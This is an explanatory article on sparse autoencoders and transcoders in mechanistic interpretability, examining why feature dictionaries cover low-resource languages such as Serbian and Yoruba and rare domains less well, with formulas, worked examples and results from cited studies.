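# How well sparse feature dictionaries cover low-resource languages and rare domains

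## What is a feature dictionary, and what does it mean for it to cover a language?

A feature dictionary is a set of directions inside a language model. Each direction, or feature, ideally stands for one thing the model can represent, such as a Polish surname, a legal formula or the idea of drought. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain neural networks through their internal workings, learn these directions by training a second, simpler network on the numbers that pass through the model as it processes text. They use the features to work out why a model gave a particular answer, to watch for unsafe behaviour and to steer output. The text they run through the model is often a sample of web pages or chat logs, and it is often mostly in English.

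A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, which a stack of layers updates one after another. In each layer, an attention component moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. A vector taken at one layer and one token is called an activation. Single neurons are poor units for explaining a model because most respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

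### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the smearing. It turns an activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few entries that are left. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the general form as

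$$z = f(h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz$$

Each column of the matrix $D$ is one feature, each entry of $z$ says how strongly that feature is active on this token, and $b$ is a constant offset. In the simplest encoder $f$, every feature has its own detector vector. The encoder takes the dot product of that vector with the activation, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Training then minimises

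$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\,\right]$$

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, and $\Omega(z)$ penalizes feature activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code but a less accurate reconstruction. In many SAEs, $\Omega$ is the sum of the feature activations, and penalizing it has the side effect of shrinking them. Newer designs set each feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold (JumpReLU), or keep only the $k$ largest activations (TopK).

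This loss favors features that reduce error on the training text, and it has no term for meaning or language. Concepts that seldom occur in that text therefore tend not to get a feature.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes a state of the model and leaves open how the model got there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept the architecture and changed the target. Their transcoder receives the input $x$ of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

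$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1$$

The benefit of transcoders is that an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same token is its activation multiplied by a fixed number, which can be computed from the weights without running a prompt. Transcoder features are also about as easy to interpret as those of an SAE. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random SAE features. They judged each feature by the text that activated it most strongly in OpenWebText, a corpus of mostly English web pages, so the result is about how interpretable the features are in English.

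A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes a step further. Its features take their input at one layer but contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Ameisen and colleagues, who built their method around it, write the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$. The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty. This design removes a lot of repetition. On an analogy prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, one amplifying the next, and the CLT folded them into features at layer 1. The price is that the CLT may no longer follow the steps the model really takes. In the same example the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark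 features reinforcing each other, and the CLT graph contained no trace of it.

### Replacement models, attribution graphs and error nodes

With a transcoder for every layer, researchers can replace all the model's MLPs and run the result, which is called a replacement model. Small errors in early layers compound in later ones, so the replacement model matches the original imperfectly. The best one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because they had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

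To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model had on that prompt, and at each layer and token they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are the right ones.

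An attribution graph is a map of this corrected model on this prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the leftover errors and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the source's activation times the strength of the connection between the two. The edges arriving at a feature add up to its input before thresholding, so the graph divides the credit for each feature's activity completely. Raw graphs can have millions of edges, and researchers prune them to the nodes that carry most of the influence on the output.

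The leftover errors appear in the graph as error nodes. Every graph contains them because no trained dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly, which Ameisen and colleagues attribute partly to dictionaries being too small to hold a feature for every concept the model may represent. An error node influences later nodes but has no incoming edges, so causes cannot be traced back past it. In one example they traced, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not find what had triggered the refusal. A gap in the dictionary can also distort a graph less visibly.

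### How researchers measure a dictionary

Four measures recur in the literature, and an invented example helps to fix them.

*Explained variance* is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reconstructs:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

with $\bar{h}$ the average activation. (For a transcoder, $h$ stands for the MLP's output.) If activations lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their mean, and reconstructions miss by 10, explained variance is 0.80. Some papers report a normalised error instead. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, divide by the average squared length of the activations without subtracting the mean, so one minus their figure only approximates explained variance. The denominator matters for comparing languages too: where activations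 vary less around their mean, the same absolute miss gives a lower score.

*L0* is the average number of features active on a token. For example, four tokens with 80, 95, 70 and 115 active features give an L0 of 90. L0 should be reported with any reconstruction figure, because a dictionary can usually improve its accuracy by using more active features. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and a normalised error of 21.7%. On the 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features had an L0 of 88 and an error of about 11.5%.

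The *loss increase* measures how much the dictionary's misses worsen the model's predictions. Researchers measure the model's loss on next-token prediction, replace the real activation with the reconstruction, and measure the loss again. If it goes from 3.00 to 3.12, the increase is 0.12. For scale, Dunefsky and colleagues also record the loss when they replace the MLP's output with its average, which amounts to having no dictionary.

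A graph's *replacement score* is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes only through features. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error node, and that feature gets 75% of its input from the tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. A related score, completeness, gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's direct input comes from sources other than error nodes. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues obtained nearly equal completeness from a CLT and from ordinary transcoders (0.80 and 0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Definitions also differ between tools; for example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts only the influence that passes through features already sorted into groups.

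*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports explained variance of 0.7 to 0.8, replacement scores around 0.8 and completeness around 0.95 for CLTs on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. A dictionary can do better than another on one measure and worse on a different one. In experiments by Der and colleagues, one dictionary reconstructed single tokens slightly worse than its rival but had the better replacement score. They also found that the graph scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six. They left the cause open, but the rise is a reason to match prompts for length before comparing their scores.

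Each of these figures is an average over some body of text, so a good score on English web pages is very weak evidence that the dictionary covers Yoruba well.

### Three senses of coverage

Coverage is the extent to which a dictionary has features for the concepts a model uses on a given kind of text. For example, given a Serbian sentence with the word *suša* (drought), we can ask whether the dictionary has a feature for drought (existence), whether that feature is active on *suša* (firing), and whether a user could tell from the feature's written label that it is active on that word (labelling). A dictionary may pass one of these tests and fail the others.

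It can be hard to tell whether a dictionary has a feature for a given concept. Der and colleagues ran a blog outline about car safety through a per-token SAE and found no automotive feature among the 128 most active. A second dictionary for the same model, trained on averages over whole conversational turns, did have one, so the model evidently carried the information that the first list lacked. They picked this example by hand, so it shows only that this can happen. A concept may also be split across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

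A suitable feature may exist and still not fire. In what researchers call absorption, a narrower feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. The standard example is a feature for American cities that doesn't fire on New York or Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. Similarly, a drought feature could fail to fire on *suša* because a feature for Serbian weather words fires instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

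Labels are the least reliable of the three. Usually another language model writes them after seeing the texts on which a feature is most active; Der and colleagues showed it the top 25. If all 25 are in English, the label will probably not mention Serbian, even if the feature is also active on Serbian text. Some of their labels do mention multiple languages, such as "Metaphor, analogy, and simile contexts across languages", but this one doesn't specify which. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9. They could correct the mistake only because an arithmetic feature can be checked on every possible input, which is impossible for a feature for drought.

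### Low-resource languages and rare domains

A low-resource language is one with little text in the training data, however many people speak it. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers and counts as low-resource for most models. Whether a language is low-resource depends on the corpus. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a series of small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in different proportions. Arabic made up a fifth of the text in the balanced version and 2.5% in the version with 90% English, so it was plentiful in one model's training data and scarce in the other's. The dictionary also has its own training corpus, and a language can be reasonably common in the model's corpus but nearly missing from the dictionary's. This is the worst combination for coverage, because the model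 then has concepts for which the dictionary had no chance to learn features.

A rare domain is a subject or kind of text that seldom occurs in the dictionary's training data. Rarity too is a matter of degree, and it depends on the dataset. For example, case law is rare in chat logs but common in a legal archive. Some texts are rare in both language and domain, such as a dosage leaflet in Yoruba.

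Poor results on such text can have three causes. The model may represent the language or subject badly. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split words into fragments that early layers have to reassemble. Or the model may handle the text well but the dictionary may lack the features for it. Harrasse and colleagues tried to control for the last two by training their tokenizers on equal amounts of all five languages and their CLTs on a balanced sample. They consider a fair comparison between languages impossible if the dictionary's features are skewed towards a dominant one. Most published dictionaries are trained without such precautions.

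An encoder can only activate features in its dictionary, and any feature whose detector overlaps enough with an activation will fire. So when a Serbian or Yoruba prompt activates features that also fire on English text, the central question is whether the model uses one representation for several languages or the dictionary just lacks a closer match.

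## Why do rare languages and subjects get fewer features?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn by minimising a loss averaged over all the tokens in their training text. If one token in a thousand is Serbian, errors on Serbian carry a thousandth of the weight in that average, so a dictionary can reach a low loss while reconstructing Serbian badly.

The effect of one extra feature is easy to write down. Suppose the feature fires on a share $p$ of all tokens. Where it fires, it lowers the squared reconstruction error by $\Delta$ on average and raises the sparsity penalty by $\lambda c$. The loss then falls by

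$$p\,(\Delta - \lambda c)$$

In a made-up example, a feature for the English word "however" fires on one token in 1,000 and reduces the loss by a net 2 each time, which lowers the average training loss by 0.002. A feature for a Yoruba farming term fires on one token in 10 million and reduces the loss by a net 10 each time, which lowers the average by 0.000001. The English feature lowers the average loss 2,000 times as much, even though the Yoruba feature reduces the loss five times as much each time it fires.

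This matters because a dictionary with 16,384 features can hold only 16,384 directions. The sparsity penalty also limits how many features can be active on one token, so features that contribute little to reconstructing that token tend to be inactive. Training adjusts a feature mainly on tokens where it is active, so there are very few chances to fit a feature to a concept that appears only a handful of times.

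However, $\Delta$ is the error a feature removes beyond what the other features already remove. If the model represents drought by the same direction in English and Serbian, a drought feature learned from English will also remove most of the error on *suša*, and a separate Serbian feature would remove almost no further error. The relevant $p$ is the frequency of drought across all languages combined. The frequency argument therefore predicts a shortage of features mainly where the model uses a direction for only one language, as it might for Serbian case endings or the names of Serbian institutions.

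### A worked example

Suppose a concept occurs once in every 10,000 tokens of any language, and a dictionary trains on 200 million tokens with the language mix of the web. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), which tests feature labels in English, Russian and Serbian, gives figures for that mix. In recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, English is the main language of roughly 40–45% of pages, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of 0.2–0.27%. Karne also cites a 2016 estimate from Serbia's domain registry that people write about 70% of Serbian in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic. The table uses values within these ranges and adds a specialised term that occurs once in a million tokens.

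| Form | Assumed share of text | Tokens seen | Occurrences of the common concept | Occurrences of the specialised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42% | 84 million | 8,400 | 84 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 13 million | 1,300 | 13 |
| Serbian, Latin script | 0.175% | 350,000 | 35 | 0.35 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 0.075% | 150,000 | 15 | 0.15 |

These numbers are only illustrative because the shares count pages, not tokens. Common Crawl runs a language detector on each HTML page and records the main language, so a long English article and a short Serbian notice count the same. The split between the scripts is also uncertain. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) describes them as about equally common in everyday life, which would raise the Cyrillic count from 15 to 25. Neither uncertainty is large enough to close a gap of several hundred to one.

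The length of the run is realistic for academic work. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained most of the dictionaries in *FaithfulSAE* on 100 million tokens. A longer run increases the number of examples only in proportion to its length. For the common concept to appear 8,400 times in Serbian Cyrillic, the run would need 112 billion tokens of this mix, or 84 million if all of them were in Serbian Cyrillic. Changing the mix therefore takes far fewer tokens than lengthening the run.

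The two kinds of rarity multiply in the last column. A legal or medical term that appears 84 times in English text will probably not appear in Serbian Cyrillic at all. If the model represents the Serbian term with a different direction from the English one, the dictionary would then have no examples from which to learn that direction.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

In the best-known measurement of this effect, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. To test whether a concept had a feature, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the phrase's last token, and had Claude write a description of each. A human rater then judged whether any description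 singled out the concept.

They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They also counted how often each name occurred in a stand-in for the SAE's training text. Commonly mentioned elements nearly always had a feature, while those seldom mentioned usually had none. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which a feature became likely was similar in all four categories.

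In each dictionary, that threshold, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature, was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The other features were "dead", meaning that they never fired. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million live features. Templeton and colleagues concluded that a concept seen once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion live features.

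We can apply this rule to the worked example, though the rule comes from one model and may not carry over to others. The English form of the concept makes up about one in 24,000 tokens in the whole run, so a dictionary needs about 24,000 live features to have an even chance of including one for it. The Serbian Cyrillic form makes up about one in 13 million tokens, so the same chance requires roughly 13 million live features, slightly more than Anthropic's largest dictionary had. If the model uses one direction for the concept in every language, the frequency is one in 10,000, and about 10,000 live features are enough for an even chance.

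Counts of dead features can also include working features for rare languages. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. A working feature for the Serbian Cyrillic form would fire 0.75 times on average in a sample of that size, and if occurrences are independent, it would look dead nearly half the time. Pruning features that stay inactive on mostly English text could therefore remove features for rare languages.

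Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary are also finer versions of features that a smaller one already has. A San Francisco feature in the 1-million SAE corresponded to two features in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the 34-million one. Larger dictionaries also added new subjects. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart near the San Francisco feature in the smallest. Greater width therefore helps with rare concepts, but doubling a dictionary's size will not double the number of rare concepts it covers.

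This evidence has several limitations. The test counted a concept as present only if a written description named it, so a concept could be marked missing because its feature was poorly labeled. A feature that ranked sixth on the last token didn't count. The researchers searched only for exact matches to single-word names, and they didn't compare languages. Applying the result to Serbian is an inference, based on the training loss treating rare elements and rare languages the same way.

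A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept may still represent it by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. A dictionary could similarly represent the Serbian word for "drought" through a general drought feature and a general Serbian feature. The reconstruction may be accurate enough, but a person looking for a single feature to monitor won't find one.

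The London boroughs are the most useful example for separating the possible causes. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Since the model could list the rest, a shortage of features in the dictionary (or a problem with their descriptions) explains this gap better than missing information in the model does. The cause is less clear for the elements and cities. The SAEs were trained on a mixture very similar to the model's training text, so the researchers could not tell whether a concept's frequency affected its chance of having a feature through the model's training or through the SAE's.

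### Which errors shrink as dictionaries grow?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found signs that part of the reconstruction error does not come from missing features, so a wider dictionary might not remove it. They used open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and for Google's Gemma 2 models, the latter from the suite described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Varma and colleagues, 2024). They tested these SAEs on about 247,000 activations from the Pile, a large and mostly English text collection, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct.

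For each SAE they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation:

$$h - \hat{h} \approx Bh$$

They called $Bh$ the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. A missing feature should appear in the linear error. If the dictionary has no drought direction, its error on a sentence about drought contains that direction, scaled by how strongly the model represents drought there. A matrix can estimate that strength from the activation, at least approximately, and so predict that part of the error.

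The linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew wider, while the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance as long as L0 was fixed. The nonlinear error fell when the SAE could use more active features. Because only the linear error shrank with dictionary width, Engels and colleagues concluded that it probably contains the features a dictionary has yet to learn. In support of this, an SAE they trained on the nonlinear error alone reconstructed it less accurately and produced less interpretable features than one trained on the linear error.

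On this account, widening a dictionary can help with Serbian by supplying missing features, but it will leave the nonlinear error about the same. When the researchers extrapolated their curves to very large dictionaries, some linear error remained, so no dictionary of practical size would supply all the missing features. They also found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. If that holds across languages, which can't be determined from their data, a larger dictionary would reconstruct both English and Serbian better but would still do worse on Serbian.

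Later theoretical work suggests that SAEs can also lose concepts for reasons unrelated to how often they appear in the text. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues solved a simplified SAE exactly and found that it shrinks true features, sometimes until they vanish, unless very few are active at once. They propose giving some dimensions less weight in the loss. Their theory gives every feature the same chance of being active, so it doesn't cover the difference in frequency between common and rare languages or subjects. Rarity even helps in their theory, because features that seldom occur together interfere less.

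In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial data made from 128 known features that occurred at unequal frequencies. The training method set targets for how often each learned feature should fire. It recovered all of the features when the targets covered the right range of frequencies, but only 3.9% of them when the targets did not. This setting is much cleaner than a language model, but the result shows that a dictionary can miss nearly all features if its training assumes the wrong frequencies.

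### What text do researchers train dictionaries on?

The worked example assumed an ordinary sample of the web. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always leaned towards English, and dictionaries trained on such samples also favour English. Researchers can choose a different mix of training data, and those in the table below made quite different choices.

| Source | Models | Text used to train the dictionary | Balance of languages |
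|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | A mixture very similar to the model's own training text | Shares not stated |
| Cho and colleagues, web versions | Five models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B | The Pile or FineWeb, a filtered web collection | English-dominated |
| Cho and colleagues, self-generated versions | The same five and two Pythia models | Text the model writes with no prompt | Whatever the model tends to write |
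| *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) | Gemma 2 2B | About 500 million tokens of English Wikipedia, plus articles from the 128 largest other Wikipedias | Multilingual, with the mix of other languages set by numbers of active users |
| Harrasse and colleagues | Small models trained for the study | A balanced sample of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese | Equal shares |

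Calling the Wikipedia mixture "multilingual" doesn't specify how much text it has in each language. It includes many languages that a mostly English web sample would barely cover, but a language with few active Wikipedia editors gets a small share even if many people speak it. Yoruba, for example, would gain less from such a mixture than Swedish.

Training the dictionary on text the model generates probably does little for rare languages, even if it helps match the dictionary to what the model has learned. Without a prompt, a model will mostly generate what was most common in its own training data. When Cho and colleagues had Gemma 2B generate 121 million tokens, about 6.6% of its 256,000 vocabulary entries never appeared, leaving the dictionary with no examples of nearly 17,000 entries. Cho and colleagues don't break these down by language.

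### Weak representation in the model

Low coverage can also result from the model's own limits. If a model has learned so little Yoruba that it represents the word for drought like any other farming word, it has no separate direction for a dictionary to capture, and adding Yoruba text to the dictionary's training data won't create one.

Google's technical reports *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 2* (2024) describe both generations' training text as primarily English and say that Google did not train the models for top multilingual performance. When a Gemma 2 dictionary does badly on a low-resource language, the model itself may be a large part of the cause.

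Training a dictionary on text that the model handles poorly may even make the dictionary less reliable. Cho and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting point and counted the features that appeared in both. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features matched when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated, compared with 13% for FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers unlike the model's training data. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 71% and 61%. But in all five models where they compared generated text with ordinary web text from the Pile, the Pile gave slightly more stable features. Instruction data also differs from Yoruba in many ways, so these results are only weak evidence about unfamiliar languages.

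The London boroughs example suggests one way to tell the causes apart, which is to question the model directly. If it answers questions about drought correctly in Serbian, it must represent the concept somewhere, though perhaps not at the layer under study. Another way is to train a simple classifier on the original activations. If the classifier can separate Serbian sentences about drought from other Serbian sentences and the dictionary's features cannot, the dictionary is losing information that the model has. If both fail at every layer, a weak representation in the model is more likely. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison. Even a clear loss doesn't prove that the feature is missing, because it may exist but fail to fire.

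### Fragmented tokenization

Tokenizers, like feature dictionaries, depend on frequency. They usually give common strings their own tokens and split rare ones into pieces. Gemma's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 256,000 entries and splits anything else into bytes. Ethiopic script takes three bytes per letter, so a five-letter word could become as many as fifteen tokens.

Splitting words into pieces makes them harder for a dictionary to represent. The model can't identify a word until it reaches the last pieces, so activations on the earlier ones may hold little more than a guess about the rest. The dictionary then uses features for fragments, and averages such as L0 and explained variance partly reflect how it handles pieces of words. A drought feature that fires only on the last piece of *suša* is working correctly, but it would look unreliable in a count over all tokens.

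A tokenizer can suit a language better than the model does. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates from Gemma's vocabulary that Google trained the tokenizer on text that was 45.7% English and 28.4% in other languages. It also estimates that this text emphasized Latin and Cyrillic scripts more than the text used for the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google took Gemma's vocabulary from its multilingual Gemini models. The tokenizer may therefore split Serbian into fairly large pieces even if the model was trained on little Serbian.

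Serbian allows a partial test of the effect of tokenization, because its two scripts spell the same words with no tokens in common. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne ran 30 sentences in both scripts through SAEs for five Gemma 3 models. The active features for the two versions of a sentence had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Most of the same features evidently fire even when the tokens are completely different. But Karne had chosen sentences with similar token counts in both scripts, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of heavy splitting. Karne's later study of 300 sentences comes closer to testing that, and found almost no relation between the feature overlap of the two versions and the difference in their token counts.

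Fragmentation is therefore unlikely to explain gaps between the Serbian scripts in Gemma. It remains a plausible explanation for languages whose scripts get few vocabulary entries, where token counts can differ much more than they do between the Serbian scripts.

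## How much does dictionary quality differ between languages, and is the training text to blame?

If frequency were the whole explanation, a dictionary trained on equal amounts of every language would cover them all about equally well. The closest thing to a test of this uses Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that Cohere Labs built for more than 70 languages. For Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, Farseen Shaikh and two teammates trained SAEs on a balanced sample of web text in 61 languages. They trained one SAE for each of Tiny Aya's four versions, a general one and three tuned for different regions of the world. Each SAE has 16,384 features and works on the activations at layer 28 of 36.

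On average, the SAEs reconstruct well. Explained variance lies between 0.943 and 0.950, L0 between 140 and 154, and almost no features are dead. But the team reports these figures for each version of the model, not for each language, and poor reconstruction in one language may barely change an average over 61. If 60 languages had an explained variance of 0.954 and the last had 0.70, the average would still be 0.95.

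### Active features per token in Tiny Aya

What the team did measure for each language is the number of active features per token. They used about 1,000 sentences from FLORES-200, a benchmark that has the same sentences in some 200 languages, so the content is the same throughout. These are some of the results for the general version:

| Language | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| Irish | 645 |
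| Welsh | 398 |
| Yoruba, Malagasy | 218 |
| Polish, Maltese | 215 |
| English | 143 |
| Nepali | 105 |
| Hindi | 103 |
| Marathi | 101 |
| Gujarati | 90 |

Irish text activates about seven times as many features as Gujarati text. Without Irish and Welsh, which are extreme outliers, the highest count is still 2.4 times the lowest. The languages had balanced shares of the dictionary's training text, so unequal shares don't explain this spread well. The counts also don't follow the usual ranking of languages by resources. Polish has far more text online than Maltese but the same count, and Hindi has a much lower count than Yoruba.

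The gap between languages might come from tokenization rather than training text. Across the 61 languages, the number of active features has a weak negative rank correlation (−0.16) with how finely the tokenizer splits the text. The team reasoned that if splitting caused the gap, the most fragmented languages would have the most features per token, but the heavily split Indian languages have the fewest. This rules out the explanation that splitting causes the gap by raising the feature count. Splitting could still lower the count, since a word fragment gives the model less to represent than a whole word.

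The ranking also depends on the unit. Per character, Gujarati activates about 74 features, most European languages about 30, and Irish about 223, which moves Gujarati from last place to the middle. Dividing the per-token counts by the per-character counts suggests that a Gujarati token covers about 1.2 characters and an Irish one about 2.9. Neither unit is neutral, because the amount of meaning per token or character varies between languages. A count per sentence would at least hold the meaning fixed. Irish ranks high on both measures, but its text is also slightly more fragmented than English text, so the team doesn't rule out tokenization as part of the reason.

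### Why a high count is neither good nor bad

Both good and bad coverage can produce either a large or a small number of active features. If the dictionary has no feature close to an Irish word, it might rebuild the activation from thirty loosely related features. The count is then high and the reconstruction decent, but a person couldn't read the word's meaning from those features. If the dictionary also has no feature close to a Gujarati word, and none of the loosely related features reaches its threshold, the count is low and the error large. A word that the dictionary covers well could also have a low count, because one precise feature accounts for most of the activation, or a high one, because the model represents many things about the word.

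To tell these cases apart, we would need each language's reconstruction error alongside its count, and some check of what the active features mean. Cohere Labs' figures include only the counts, and the team is careful not to conclude that the model serves low-count languages worse.

During training, the SAEs kept 64 features per token on average, but the released versions apply a fixed threshold to each feature, which lets about 140 through. Fixed thresholds could favour any language whose activations are larger. The team therefore trusts comparisons between languages more than the absolute numbers.

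They also tested whether feature activity follows the quality of the model's output. They had Tiny Aya write 30 answers to open-ended Thai prompts and compared how strongly Thai features fired with a quality score from another language model. The correlation was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.41. In one probe, the model wrote in flawless Thai that Ayutthaya, Thailand's former royal capital, was an Indian television actress. Thirty answers can only rule out a strong relation, but the results fit the idea that these features respond to which language the text is in and little to whether it makes sense.

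High counts also distort attempts to find features that belong to one language. The team first called a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its firing was in a single language. By that rule, 752 of the 941 language-specific features were Irish, in large part because Irish has a high count. In a comparison of only Irish and Gujarati, on equal numbers of tokens, a feature with no preference for either would still have 645 / (645 + 90), or 88%, of its firing in Irish. The team corrected for this by giving every language the same total firing before calculating the shares.

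After the correction, 226 features (1.4%) were language-specific, and Irish still had 93 of them. Forty of the 61 languages had one or none. About 76% of features fired broadly across languages and scripts, though the loose thresholds probably inflate that share. So even balanced training text produced very few language-specific features at this layer and width. The classification can't show whether the broad features represent meaning in each language, which would make this harmless, or only fire weakly on everything, which would make it a serious gap.

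The training text left out Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu, although they are among the main languages of the model version tuned for Africa and West Asia. The team concludes that the SAEs cannot represent these six languages, and it used Yoruba, Javanese and Amharic for its low-resource analysis instead. The conclusion is probably too strong, because a feature learned from other languages could still fire on Zulu if the model uses the same direction there. The omission would make a good experiment, since the developers meant the model to handle both Zulu and Yoruba, but only Yoruba was in the dictionary's training text. If the dictionary reconstructed the model's activations much worse on Zulu than on Yoruba, after allowing for tokenization and for how well the model handles each language, the training text would be the likely cause.

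### Reconstruction figures by language

Reconstruction figures for individual languages are scarce. One useful set comes from Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained an SAE on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B with 250 million tokens of the mostly English Pile. On web text in nine languages, they then measured the *loss recovered*, a rescaled version of the loss increase:

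$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. The score is 1 for a perfect dictionary and 0 for one that does no better than setting the activations to zero.

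| Language | Loss recovered | Share not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.929 | 7.2% |
| English | 0.926 | 7.4% |
| Indonesian | 0.921 | 8.0% |
| German | 0.903 | 9.7% |
| Dutch | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| Japanese | 0.876 | 12.4% |
| Finnish | 0.858 | 14.2% |
| Turkish | 0.852 | 14.8% |
| Chinese | 0.812 | 18.8% |

Brinkmann and colleagues took this as confirmation that the SAE reconstructs other languages effectively. That seems right for French and Indonesian, but the unrecovered share is twice as large for Turkish as for English, and two and a half times as large for Chinese. These shortfalls are also more serious than the scores suggest, because the baseline sets a whole layer to zero, which ruins the model and makes almost any dictionary look good. If the loss were 3 normally and 12 with the layer set to zero (both numbers are invented), the reconstructions would raise it to 3.67 at a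 score of 0.926 and to 4.69 at a score of 0.812.

The baseline also affects comparisons between languages. Suppose the model is worse at German, with a normal loss of 5, and replacing the activations with zeros still raises the loss to 12. The same increase of 0.67 from the dictionary would then give a score of 0.904, almost exactly the reported German score, even though the dictionary does no more damage. A gap as large as the Chinese one is harder to explain this way, but ruling out this explanation would require the separate losses.

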